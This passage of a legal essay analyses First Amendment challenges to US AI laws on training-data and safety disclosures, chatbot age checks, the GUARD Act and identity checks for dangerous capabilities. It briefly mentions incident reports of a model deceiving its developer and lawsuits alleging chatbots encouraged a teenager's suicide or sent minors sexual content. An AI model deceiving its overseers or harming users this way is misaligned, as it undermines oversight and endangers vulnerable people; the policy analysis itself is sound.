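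The court did not rule on the parts of A.B. 587 that required companies to disclose their terms of service or explain how they enforce them in general. Smith contrasted the category reports with disclosure rules in Texas and Florida that covered moderation without naming controversial topics.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

Colorado's S.B. 24-205, passed in 2024, required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, for example in hiring or lending. Developers and the businesses using their systems also had to document and disclose certain risks. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the company argued that the law compelled speech, discriminated based on viewpoint, was vague, burdened interstate commerce and denied equal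 protection.

The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) called this the department's first intervention in a case against a state AI regulation. The department objected to an exemption for algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and said that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results." That overstates what a duty of reasonable care requires, although a developer might well alter a model's results to comply.

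Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. In a June 2026 commentary for WLF, a free-market legal foundation, Andy Jung counted this as the first win for the department's AI Litigation Task Force. It was a practical win, but it is little evidence for the constitutional claims because the state had already agreed to the pause. On May 14 the governor signed S.B. 26-189, which repealed and replaced the 2024 law.

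The dispute therefore ended without a useful precedent. xAI's compelled-speech claim would have been strongest against the duty to describe foreseeable risks of discrimination, because that duty required a judgment about harm. The claim would have been weaker against the duty of care itself, because a bank that refuses a loan based on a score is making a decision, and discrimination laws have long governed such decisions.

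The new law avoids much of the problem. Alston & Bird explains that, from January 2027, businesses must tell people when they use an automated system for an important decision, and must disclose the system's role within 30 days if the outcome is adverse. Telling a rejected tenant that software helped make the decision looks like the kind of factual disclosure *Zauderer* covers.

### California's training-data law

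xAI has so far lost its challenge to another disclosure law, California's A.B. 2013. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI have had to post a summary of their training data. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists some of the 12 required topics:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and their approximate size;
- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
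- whether they include copyrighted or personal information;
- when the developer collected the data, and whether and why it cleaned them.

xAI argues that the law compels speech, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it. He considered the summaries likely commercial speech and found that they would probably pass intermediate scrutiny. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he faulted the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom," as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported.

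The state told the Ninth Circuit that the training-data summaries help consumers choose between models, which it called "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). That argument isn't enough by itself. The summaries aren't advertisements, and in *X Corp.* Smith rejected the idea that information is commercial just because a consumer might consider it. He noted that a law could make a company list its managers' political affiliations, and some customers would care about those too.

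California's better argument is that the summaries describe how a company made a particular product. When xAI discloses the date it began collecting data, it expresses no view about politics or harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates for free speech, supports the state and wants courts to give governments substantial leeway to require companies to disclose accurate, useful facts about commercial products.

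The disclosure about data cleaning is riskier than the others because a developer that explains why it cleaned its data may have to say which text it considered hateful or false, which comes close to the opinions at issue in *X Corp.* The law requires only a high-level summary, so a company could probably answer in general terms. But at the argument on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. As of November 28, the court had not ruled and the duty remained in force.

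White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* describes an "emerging judicial consensus" that courts will treat AI disclosures as commercial speech. It cites Bernal's order and a New York ruling that dismissed a challenge to a law on personalized pricing. Two trial court rulings are weak evidence of a consensus, and the New York case was easier because the disclosure accompanies an actual offer: a shop must tell customers that an algorithm used their data to set the price.

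### Safety frameworks and incident reports

Since January 2026, California's S.B. 53 has required large developers of the most capable AI models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. According to Alston & Bird, both laws cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

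S.B. 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by numerical thresholds, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These thresholds make the definition much less vague than the Design Code's rules on using children's data and on manipulative design. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left those rules blocked in March 2026 because they were likely too vague.

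| Duty under S.B. 53 | What the developer has to state | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| List a model's release date, languages and intended uses | Facts about a product | Training-data summaries |
| Report an incident, such as a theft of the model that leads to an injury | A past event | Accident reports in other industries |
| Publish a safety framework | Its own plan, including when it considers a risk too high | The content-policy reports in *X Corp.* |
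| Summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk | A judgment about future harm | The Design Code's risk reports |

Product facts would probably get lenient review if a court considers them commercial. Incident reports don't fit that category well, because they go to a state office rather than to customers. But regulators have long required airlines to report accidents and drug makers to report side effects, and applying strict scrutiny to every such report would endanger much ordinary safety regulation, so a court would more likely treat a report of a theft or injury as part of regulating dangerous conduct. Reporting that a model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk requires more interpretation, because the developer has to judge how much the risk increased as well as state what the model did.

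The framework and risk summaries are the most vulnerable to challenge. A developer that thinks the risk of AI catastrophe is exaggerated must still publish its thresholds and assessments. California could reply that the developer may say it thinks the risk is low, but the companies in *X Corp.* could also state their own views, and this did not save A.B. 587. The state has a better argument for the duty to *have* a safety plan and follow it, since securing a model or testing it before release is conduct rather than speech. A court could uphold that duty even if it blocked the duty to publish the plan.

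California can also point out that Smith objected to reports about children's exposure to disfavored speech. S.B. 53 covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, which are mostly harms that speech alone does not cause. The exception is a chatbot that gives someone expert help with a biological weapon, because the danger comes from what it tells the user. S.B. 53 excludes information that is publicly available in similar form, so a developer need not assess every chemistry answer. A developer could still argue that this part of the assessment makes it judge the content of its own output.

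A legislature could reduce this risk by asking developers for test results instead of conclusions. Suppose a developer gives 40 novices a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a pathogen, and 18 succeed with the chatbot but only 11 with a search engine. Those numbers are facts about the product, whereas the developer could fairly object to stating that the chatbot poses an unacceptable danger to the public, because that is an opinion. The results would still depend on the choice of task, so a state that prescribed the tests would have to avoid basing them on its own disputed theory of the danger.

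## Age and identity checks for AI chatbots

A legislature can also restrict who receives a chatbot's answers without regulating the answers themselves. Since 2025, lawmakers have applied such restrictions mostly to children and mostly to *companion chatbots*, which play a friend, partner or character over many conversations. The laws differ in what a company must know about a user's age before the children's rules apply, and this determines how many adults have to prove their age.

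### California's companion chatbot laws

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called S.B. 243, has been in force since January 2026. It covers AI systems that are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. It exempts customer-service bots and video game characters that can discuss only the game. Every operator must have a protocol for preventing output about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

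S.B. 243 does not require operators to check users' ages. Its extra duties apply only to a user "the operator knows is a minor," so a company that never asks about age will have these duties toward few minors. The operator must remind a known minor every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

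A.B. 1043, California's law on age signals from devices, should change this in January 2027. It requires app developers to request the signal and treats those who receive it as knowing the user's age range, so a signal of "13 to 15" would trigger the duties in S.B. 243. The account holder enters an age and doesn't have to upload a license.

California added a stricter law, S.B. 1119, on September 10, 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law. According to the California State Senate, the law relies on A.B. 1043's age signal and requires companies to complete a risk assessment before releasing a companion chatbot. Companies must tell a parent about a credible threat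 of imminent self-harm. By default, a child's chatbot sends no notifications and has a time limit and limited memory, and only a parent can change these settings.

The time limit resembles Virginia's one-hour default for social media, which a federal judge blocked in February 2026. California can argue that its limit applies to one kind of product rather than to platforms full of other people's speech, but this works only if a chatbot's replies get less protection than people's posts. According to a California legislative committee analysis, an earlier draft of S.B. 1119 let operators either verify age or apply most of the protections to all users. Applying them to all users would spare adults the age check but give them a chatbot designed for children.

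### The GUARD Act

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), introduced by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, originally applied its age check to almost every general-purpose chatbot. Users would have needed an account, and companies would have had to freeze existing accounts until users proved their age. The Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a narrower version on April 30, 2026, according to Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The narrower version requires accounts and age checks only for "AI companions," which nobody under 18 could use, even with a parent's consent. A company could owe up to $250,000 for each violation.

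The committee's version accepts a government ID, or age information that a bank, operating system or app store took from a verified ID. A birth date the user types in is not enough by itself. California's device signal therefore probably would not qualify, and a company might need separate systems for California's law and the federal one.

The narrower definition is still broad. A chatbot can count as an AI companion if it simulates emotional interaction and "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user." A homework chatbot that comforts a student about a failed exam might qualify. The definition begins with "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction," and it is unclear whether "sustained" also applies to "emotional interaction." A cautious company would check everyone's age or train its chatbot to change the subject when a user is upset.

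The bill would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it induces minors to commit suicide or engages them in sexually explicit conduct. This provision needs no age check, and its fault requirement avoids the main weakness of Minnesota's nudification law.

The GUARD Act was still awaiting a full Senate vote in late June, according to *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), a critique from ITIF, a technology policy think tank. The House passed its own package on children's online safety on June 29 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). A Senate committee then advanced four competing proposals, some of which cover chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless," according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online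 Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

### The state laws of 2026

Eleven states had chatbot laws by June 2026 (Eichen and Leong, *Chatbot laws*, 2026). All require some disclosure that the user is talking to a machine, a response to signs of self-harm, and further protections for minors. The laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any publicly available service that primarily simulates human conversation, while those in the other states generally focus on companion chatbots. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

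*The Rest of the West*, from the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), compares West Coast laws and describes Georgia's. The strictest measure is New York State Senate Bill S.9051-B, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026).

| Measure | When the children's rules apply | What minors may not get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia S.B. 540 | When a chatbot may produce sexually explicit content | Access to that chatbot | Enacted in 2026 |
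| Oregon S.B. 1546 | When the operator knows or has reason to believe the user is a minor | Sexually explicit content, simulated emotional dependence, rewards that prolong use | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Washington H.B. 2225 | When the operator knows the user is a minor, or the service is aimed at children | "Suggestive dialogue," excessive praise, simulated romance | Takes effect January 2027 |
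| New York S.9051-B | Unless the operator has determined that the user is an adult | Flattery, personal opinions, claims to have a relationship with the user | Passed the legislature in June 2026 |

New York's bill would reverse the usual presumption by treating chatbot users as children until they pass an age check. It covers nearly any chatbot that gives ongoing replies. A 40-year-old who declines the check could not get the chatbot's personal opinion of her poem, and the chatbot could not use anything she had told it about her health in an earlier session. Operators would have to offer at least one age-check method that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to them. The legislature sent the bill to Governor Kathy Hochul on June 5, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

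### Why there is no ruling yet

Nobody appears to have challenged any of these chatbot laws under the First Amendment. Several don't take effect until 2027. Large companies may also prefer a common rule to a market in which only some of them pay for safeguards, as the lawyer Kandi Parsons says in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law* (2026), though she expects suits if states pass more restrictive laws.

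S.B. 243 is also hard to challenge before it is enforced. It lets injured people sue but gives no official specific power to enforce it, so a developer might struggle to find a proper defendant. The developer could name the attorney general, who can sue under California's general law against unfair business practices. S.B. 1119 removes this problem because both public prosecutors and families can enforce it, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

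A social media case may produce a ruling on New York's age-check methods. In November 2026, NetChoice sued to block the state's SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). The companion bill adopts the methods that act permits. If a judge finds the methods too burdensome for social media, New York will have trouble defending them for chatbots.

### Counting the output of a chatbot

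Texas requires an age check when more than a third of a website's material is sexual material harmful to minors. Applying that threshold requires a stock of material to count, which a general-purpose chatbot lacks because it writes each answer on request.

Suppose a chatbot gives a billion answers in a month, and 20 million of them, or 2%, are sexually explicit. The chatbot is far below the threshold even though it produces more explicit text than many pornographic sites. A small role-play app with 10,000 answers, 4,000 of them explicit, is above it. The larger chatbot's explicit share might also drop in September, when students return and ask millions of algebra questions, even though a teenager can still get as many explicit stories as before.

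Counting what a chatbot *could* write would be no better, since the possible answers are practically unlimited. Counting each user's conversations separately would identify the people who receive explicit material, but only after they have received it. If a chatbot exceeded the one-third threshold, the Texas rule might require an age check even for harmless questions, such as one about photosynthesis.

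An age check triggered by the request suits chatbots better. The chatbot would answer most questions without asking anyone's age, and would ask for proof the first time a user requested explicit material. The company would need a classifier to recognize those requests. The classifier would make errors, but an adult whose request was wrongly flagged could still get the answer by proving their age. This design would also keep the law close to the one upheld in *Paxton*, since minors have no right to the material behind the check.

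### Four designs

Legislatures have tried or proposed the following designs. The tests in the table are based on the assumption that a court treats a chatbot's output as speech, a question the *Garcia* court left open. If a court does not, rational-basis review would probably apply to all of the designs.

| Design | Example | Nearest ruling | Likely test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before sexual output | Georgia S.B. 540, in part | *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) | Intermediate scrutiny |
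| Check for every user | GUARD Act as introduced | *NetChoice v. Griffin* (2025), on Arkansas's social media law | Strict scrutiny |
| Parental consent at the app store | Texas App Store Accountability Act | Fifth Circuit's order of June 2026 | Intermediate scrutiny in Texas for now, unsettled elsewhere |
| Ban on companions for minors | GUARD Act as reported | *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) | Strict scrutiny |

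A state that requires an age check before a chatbot produces sexual content can argue that an explicit story is no more suitable for a 14-year-old when a machine writes it. Challengers will do best by attacking the law's definition of sexual content. Washington's "suggestive dialogue" could include a flirtatious scene in a school play, which is not obscene for teenagers. A judge who applied *Paxton* to explicit material could still apply strict scrutiny to the rest. Georgia's law has a different problem if it requires the check for any use of a chatbot because some of its output may be explicit. A state should usually win if it limits both the definition and the check to material harmful to minors.

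A state that requires chatbots to check every user would argue that it is not singling out any subject, and that a company cannot protect children without knowing which users are children. One check might also let a company give adults fewer restrictions. But most of what a chatbot writes is lawful for minors, so for most answers the check would not enforce any valid limit. It would also end anonymous use for people asking about a pregnancy, a debt or a violent husband. At the error rate in the earlier example of age estimation, a chatbot with 50 million adult users would send about 4.6 million of them to a second check. A court could treat a law that covers every chatbot as content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny, but these laws usually exist because of the content chatbots give children, as their exemptions and lists of forbidden output show.

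**Parental consent at the app store.** Texas has a favorable order, and the Fifth Circuit suggested in a footnote that the app store act "may not regulate speech at all." The store never sees users' conversations with a chatbot, so the state can argue that it is regulating a download and the accompanying contract. Challengers will answer that *Brown* also concerned sales. They can add that parents know less about what they are approving with a chatbot than with a film, because a film's content is fixed before anyone rates it, while the same chatbot may explain fractions in one conversation and role-play a jealous boyfriend in another. Teenagers can also often reach the chatbot through a web browser, which weakens the law under strict scrutiny but matters little under intermediate scrutiny.

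The best defense of a ban on AI companions for minors is that it targets a manipulative relationship and leaves every idea available elsewhere. A 15-year-old could still read romances or ask an ordinary chatbot about loneliness. Matthew Bergman, who represents families in several of the suits, told Bloomberg Government that a constitutional right to "sexual grooming by a mechanistic predator" would be repugnant to the First Amendment. His argument is persuasive about grooming, but the GUARD Act also covers a chatbot that plays a loyal friend or a fictional detective. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology compared chatbots to the video games in *Brown* because both are interactive.

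The ban is in one way harsher than the California law in *Brown*, which let parents buy the games for their children. Challengers can also propose S.B. 243's break reminders and S.B. 1119's limits on memory as less restrictive alternatives. Congress would then have to show that these protect children less well than a ban, and nobody has had time to measure how well they work. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) recommends parental controls and safeguards against documented harms rather than age checks and bans.

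### Evidence of harm

Much of the case for these laws comes from lawsuits. According to Bloomberg Government, families had filed six suits against chatbot companies by October 2025. Three involved girls aged 12 to 14 who had allegedly received sexual content or become emotionally dependent on chatbots. Florida's attorney general has since sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks the Florida complaint will show lawmakers which problems to target. Complaints are only allegations, and the companies dispute many of them.

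These cases include a record of the conversation. If a chatbot encourages a boy to kill himself and discourages him from telling his parents, a jury can read the messages. They are much more direct evidence than the correlation between violent games and aggression that California relied on in 2011. They can support liability in his case, or a law against that kind of message.

It is much weaker evidence about whether companion chatbots harm teenagers in general. Suppose that five million American teenagers use them, and that 10 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year. Even if chatbots had no effect, about 500 users would die by suicide that year, and many would leave chatbot conversations behind. A state would need to know whether more than 500 users died, and whether the teenagers who used chatbots most had already been the unhappiest.

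Research has not yet shown whether heavy chatbot use harms minors. In a 2025 experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and dependence. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so lonelier people may have chosen to use it more. The experiment also included only adults. The best studies in the Ohio social media case have the same weakness.

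A ban on AI companions would probably fail today if a court demanded the "direct causal link" that California could not show in *Brown*. It might be upheld if the judge accepted the "potentially significant connection" that satisfied Judge Eric Clay in Ohio. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would have to show even less. The Fifth Circuit's order cites an advocacy brief's assertion that app store products have exposed children to chatbots that encourage self-harm, but it does not discuss how often this happens.

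A company could produce better evidence by randomly turning off a chatbot's displays of affection for half of a group of teenagers, with their parents' consent, and comparing the two halves' sleep and friendships six months later. The results would also help a legislature decide which feature to regulate, so it would not need to ban the whole product.

### Identity checks for dangerous capabilities

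An age check does not screen out adults who want help with a pathogen or a cyberattack. To screen them, a company might ask for the user's name, employer and reason. OpenAI has required some organizations to verify themselves with a government ID before using certain advanced models through its programming interface. Because OpenAI adopted this program voluntarily, a researcher it turns away can complain or go to a competitor, but has no free-speech claim.

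The program stops being voluntary if an official imposes it by threat. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the NRA had plausibly alleged that a New York regulator violated the First Amendment by pressing insurers to stop doing business with it. Officials may still ask a company to check identities, and may explain why, but they may not threaten it with an unrelated investigation if it declines.

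The law could also require checks for activities other than getting answers from a chatbot. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Such a rule should be easier to defend, because renting computers is closer to ordinary commerce than reading an explanation is. Federal rules already require background checks for people who handle certain dangerous pathogens.

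### Anonymous readers and speakers

In *Lamont*, the 1965 case on foreign propaganda, the law only required addressees to return a card to get the mail. The Supreme Court struck it down anyway, because people in sensitive jobs would hesitate to tell the government that they wanted such mail. Justice William Douglas gave the example of schoolteachers without tenure.

*Denver Area Educational Telecommunications Consortium v. FCC* (1996) would partly answer a company that argued its own records were less frightening than the government's. A federal law required cable subscribers to submit a written request for channels with patently offensive programs. The cable operator kept the list, but the justices still worried that subscribers would not ask for fear that it might leak. *Paxton* weakens this precedent for pornographic websites but does little to weaken it for biology questions to a chatbot,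 since adults and minors both have a right to read about biology.

Two later cases protect speakers. Ohio fined Margaret McIntyre $100 after she handed out leaflets against a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers." In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court reversed the fine and called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority." *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002) concerned a village that required anyone promoting a cause door to door to first get a permit bearing their name. The permits were free and the village issued them routinely, but the Court struck down the requirement as applied to religious and political canvassers.

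The village had said it wanted to prevent crime. Justice John Paul Stevens replied that a criminal could give a false name, or knock and ask for directions. The village also had no evidence of a particular crime problem linked to canvassers. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, the only dissenter, cited the murder of two Dartmouth professors by teenagers who had posed as survey-takers.

*McIntyre* and *Watchtower* help a chatbot user who is writing something, such as an anonymous critic drafting a leaflet about a laboratory's safety record. *Lamont* is more useful to someone who only asks a question. None of the three cases involved information that might help a reader kill thousands of people, so a state can fairly argue that its interest is stronger here, though not that an identity check is too small a burden to count.

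### A model statute

Suppose a state passes a law with these terms:

- It covers chatbots that tests have shown to give novices substantial help with dangerous biology or hacking.
- The company must verify a user's legal identity before giving detailed help with growing or modifying any of 20 named pathogens, or with writing code that exploits an unrepaired flaw in someone else's software.
- The company must keep the user's name and request for three years, and police can obtain them with a warrant.
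- The attorney general can penalize knowing or reckless violations.

A graduate student asks how to grow one of the named viruses in cell culture. The chatbot gives a general explanation but asks for ID before it will discuss temperatures and timing. She declines because she is writing about a laboratory accident and does not want her name attached to the question. The developer sues the attorney general and asserts her rights along with its own. Its standing should be stronger than NetChoice's was in Ohio, because the company and the adult user want the same thing.

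The state will cite *Paxton* and argue that the check only enforces a valid limit. A user's age determines whether they have a right to pornography, and the check establishes their age. Here the relevant limit depends on intent. Federal law already forbids teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction for use in a violent crime, but a driver's license does not show what its owner intends. The state also cannot forbid ordinary adults to read about virology. Because the law applies to a list of subjects, a court that treats the answers as speech would probably apply strict scrutiny to the part on pathogens.

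If the chatbot writes exploit code and runs it against a hospital's network, a court may apply a milder test to the code under *Corley*, the DVD case. A security researcher who only wants to read the code to understand the flaw has a stronger claim to strict scrutiny.

Preventing a pandemic is plainly a compelling interest, so the dispute would be about whether the check works. Suppose 100,000 people a year ask for covered help, and 10 of them are planning an attack. The check stops six, while the other four use a stolen ID or a downloaded model. If 5% of the lawful users refuse to identify themselves, about 5,000 people go without an answer, or roughly 830 for each attacker stopped. A judge might well accept that tradeoff to prevent mass deaths, but the state would have to prove that the check stops about six in ten attackers. Attackers are too rare for anyone to measure that rate directly,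 so the state would have to rely on experiments with novices and on evidence from fraud prevention.

The developer will propose alternatives to identity checks, such as having universities vouch for their researchers without naming them to the company, or having suppliers screen orders for dangerous genetic material. The state can reply that university vouching would exclude independent researchers and that screening orders does nothing about hacking. It can also argue that its law is less restrictive than one requiring chatbots to refuse everyone. A developer that had proposed identity checks as an alternative to such a refusal law would find it hard to argue later that they are intolerable.

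The record of names and requests would be the hardest part to defend. Unlike an age check, an identity check deters attackers mainly because it leaves a record, so deleting the record would lose much of the benefit. Keeping it would create a list of people who asked about smallpox or hospital networks. Lawful users would fear being on that list, which would also be valuable to hackers. The state could require an outside custodian to store the names separately from the requests and link the two only under a warrant.

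If the log stays as written, a court would probably block the part on pathogens but might uphold the part on working exploits. The pathogen rule would have a real chance of surviving even strict scrutiny if the records were separated, users could get access through universities as well as with individual ID, and experiments showed that the chatbot helps novices much more than a library does.
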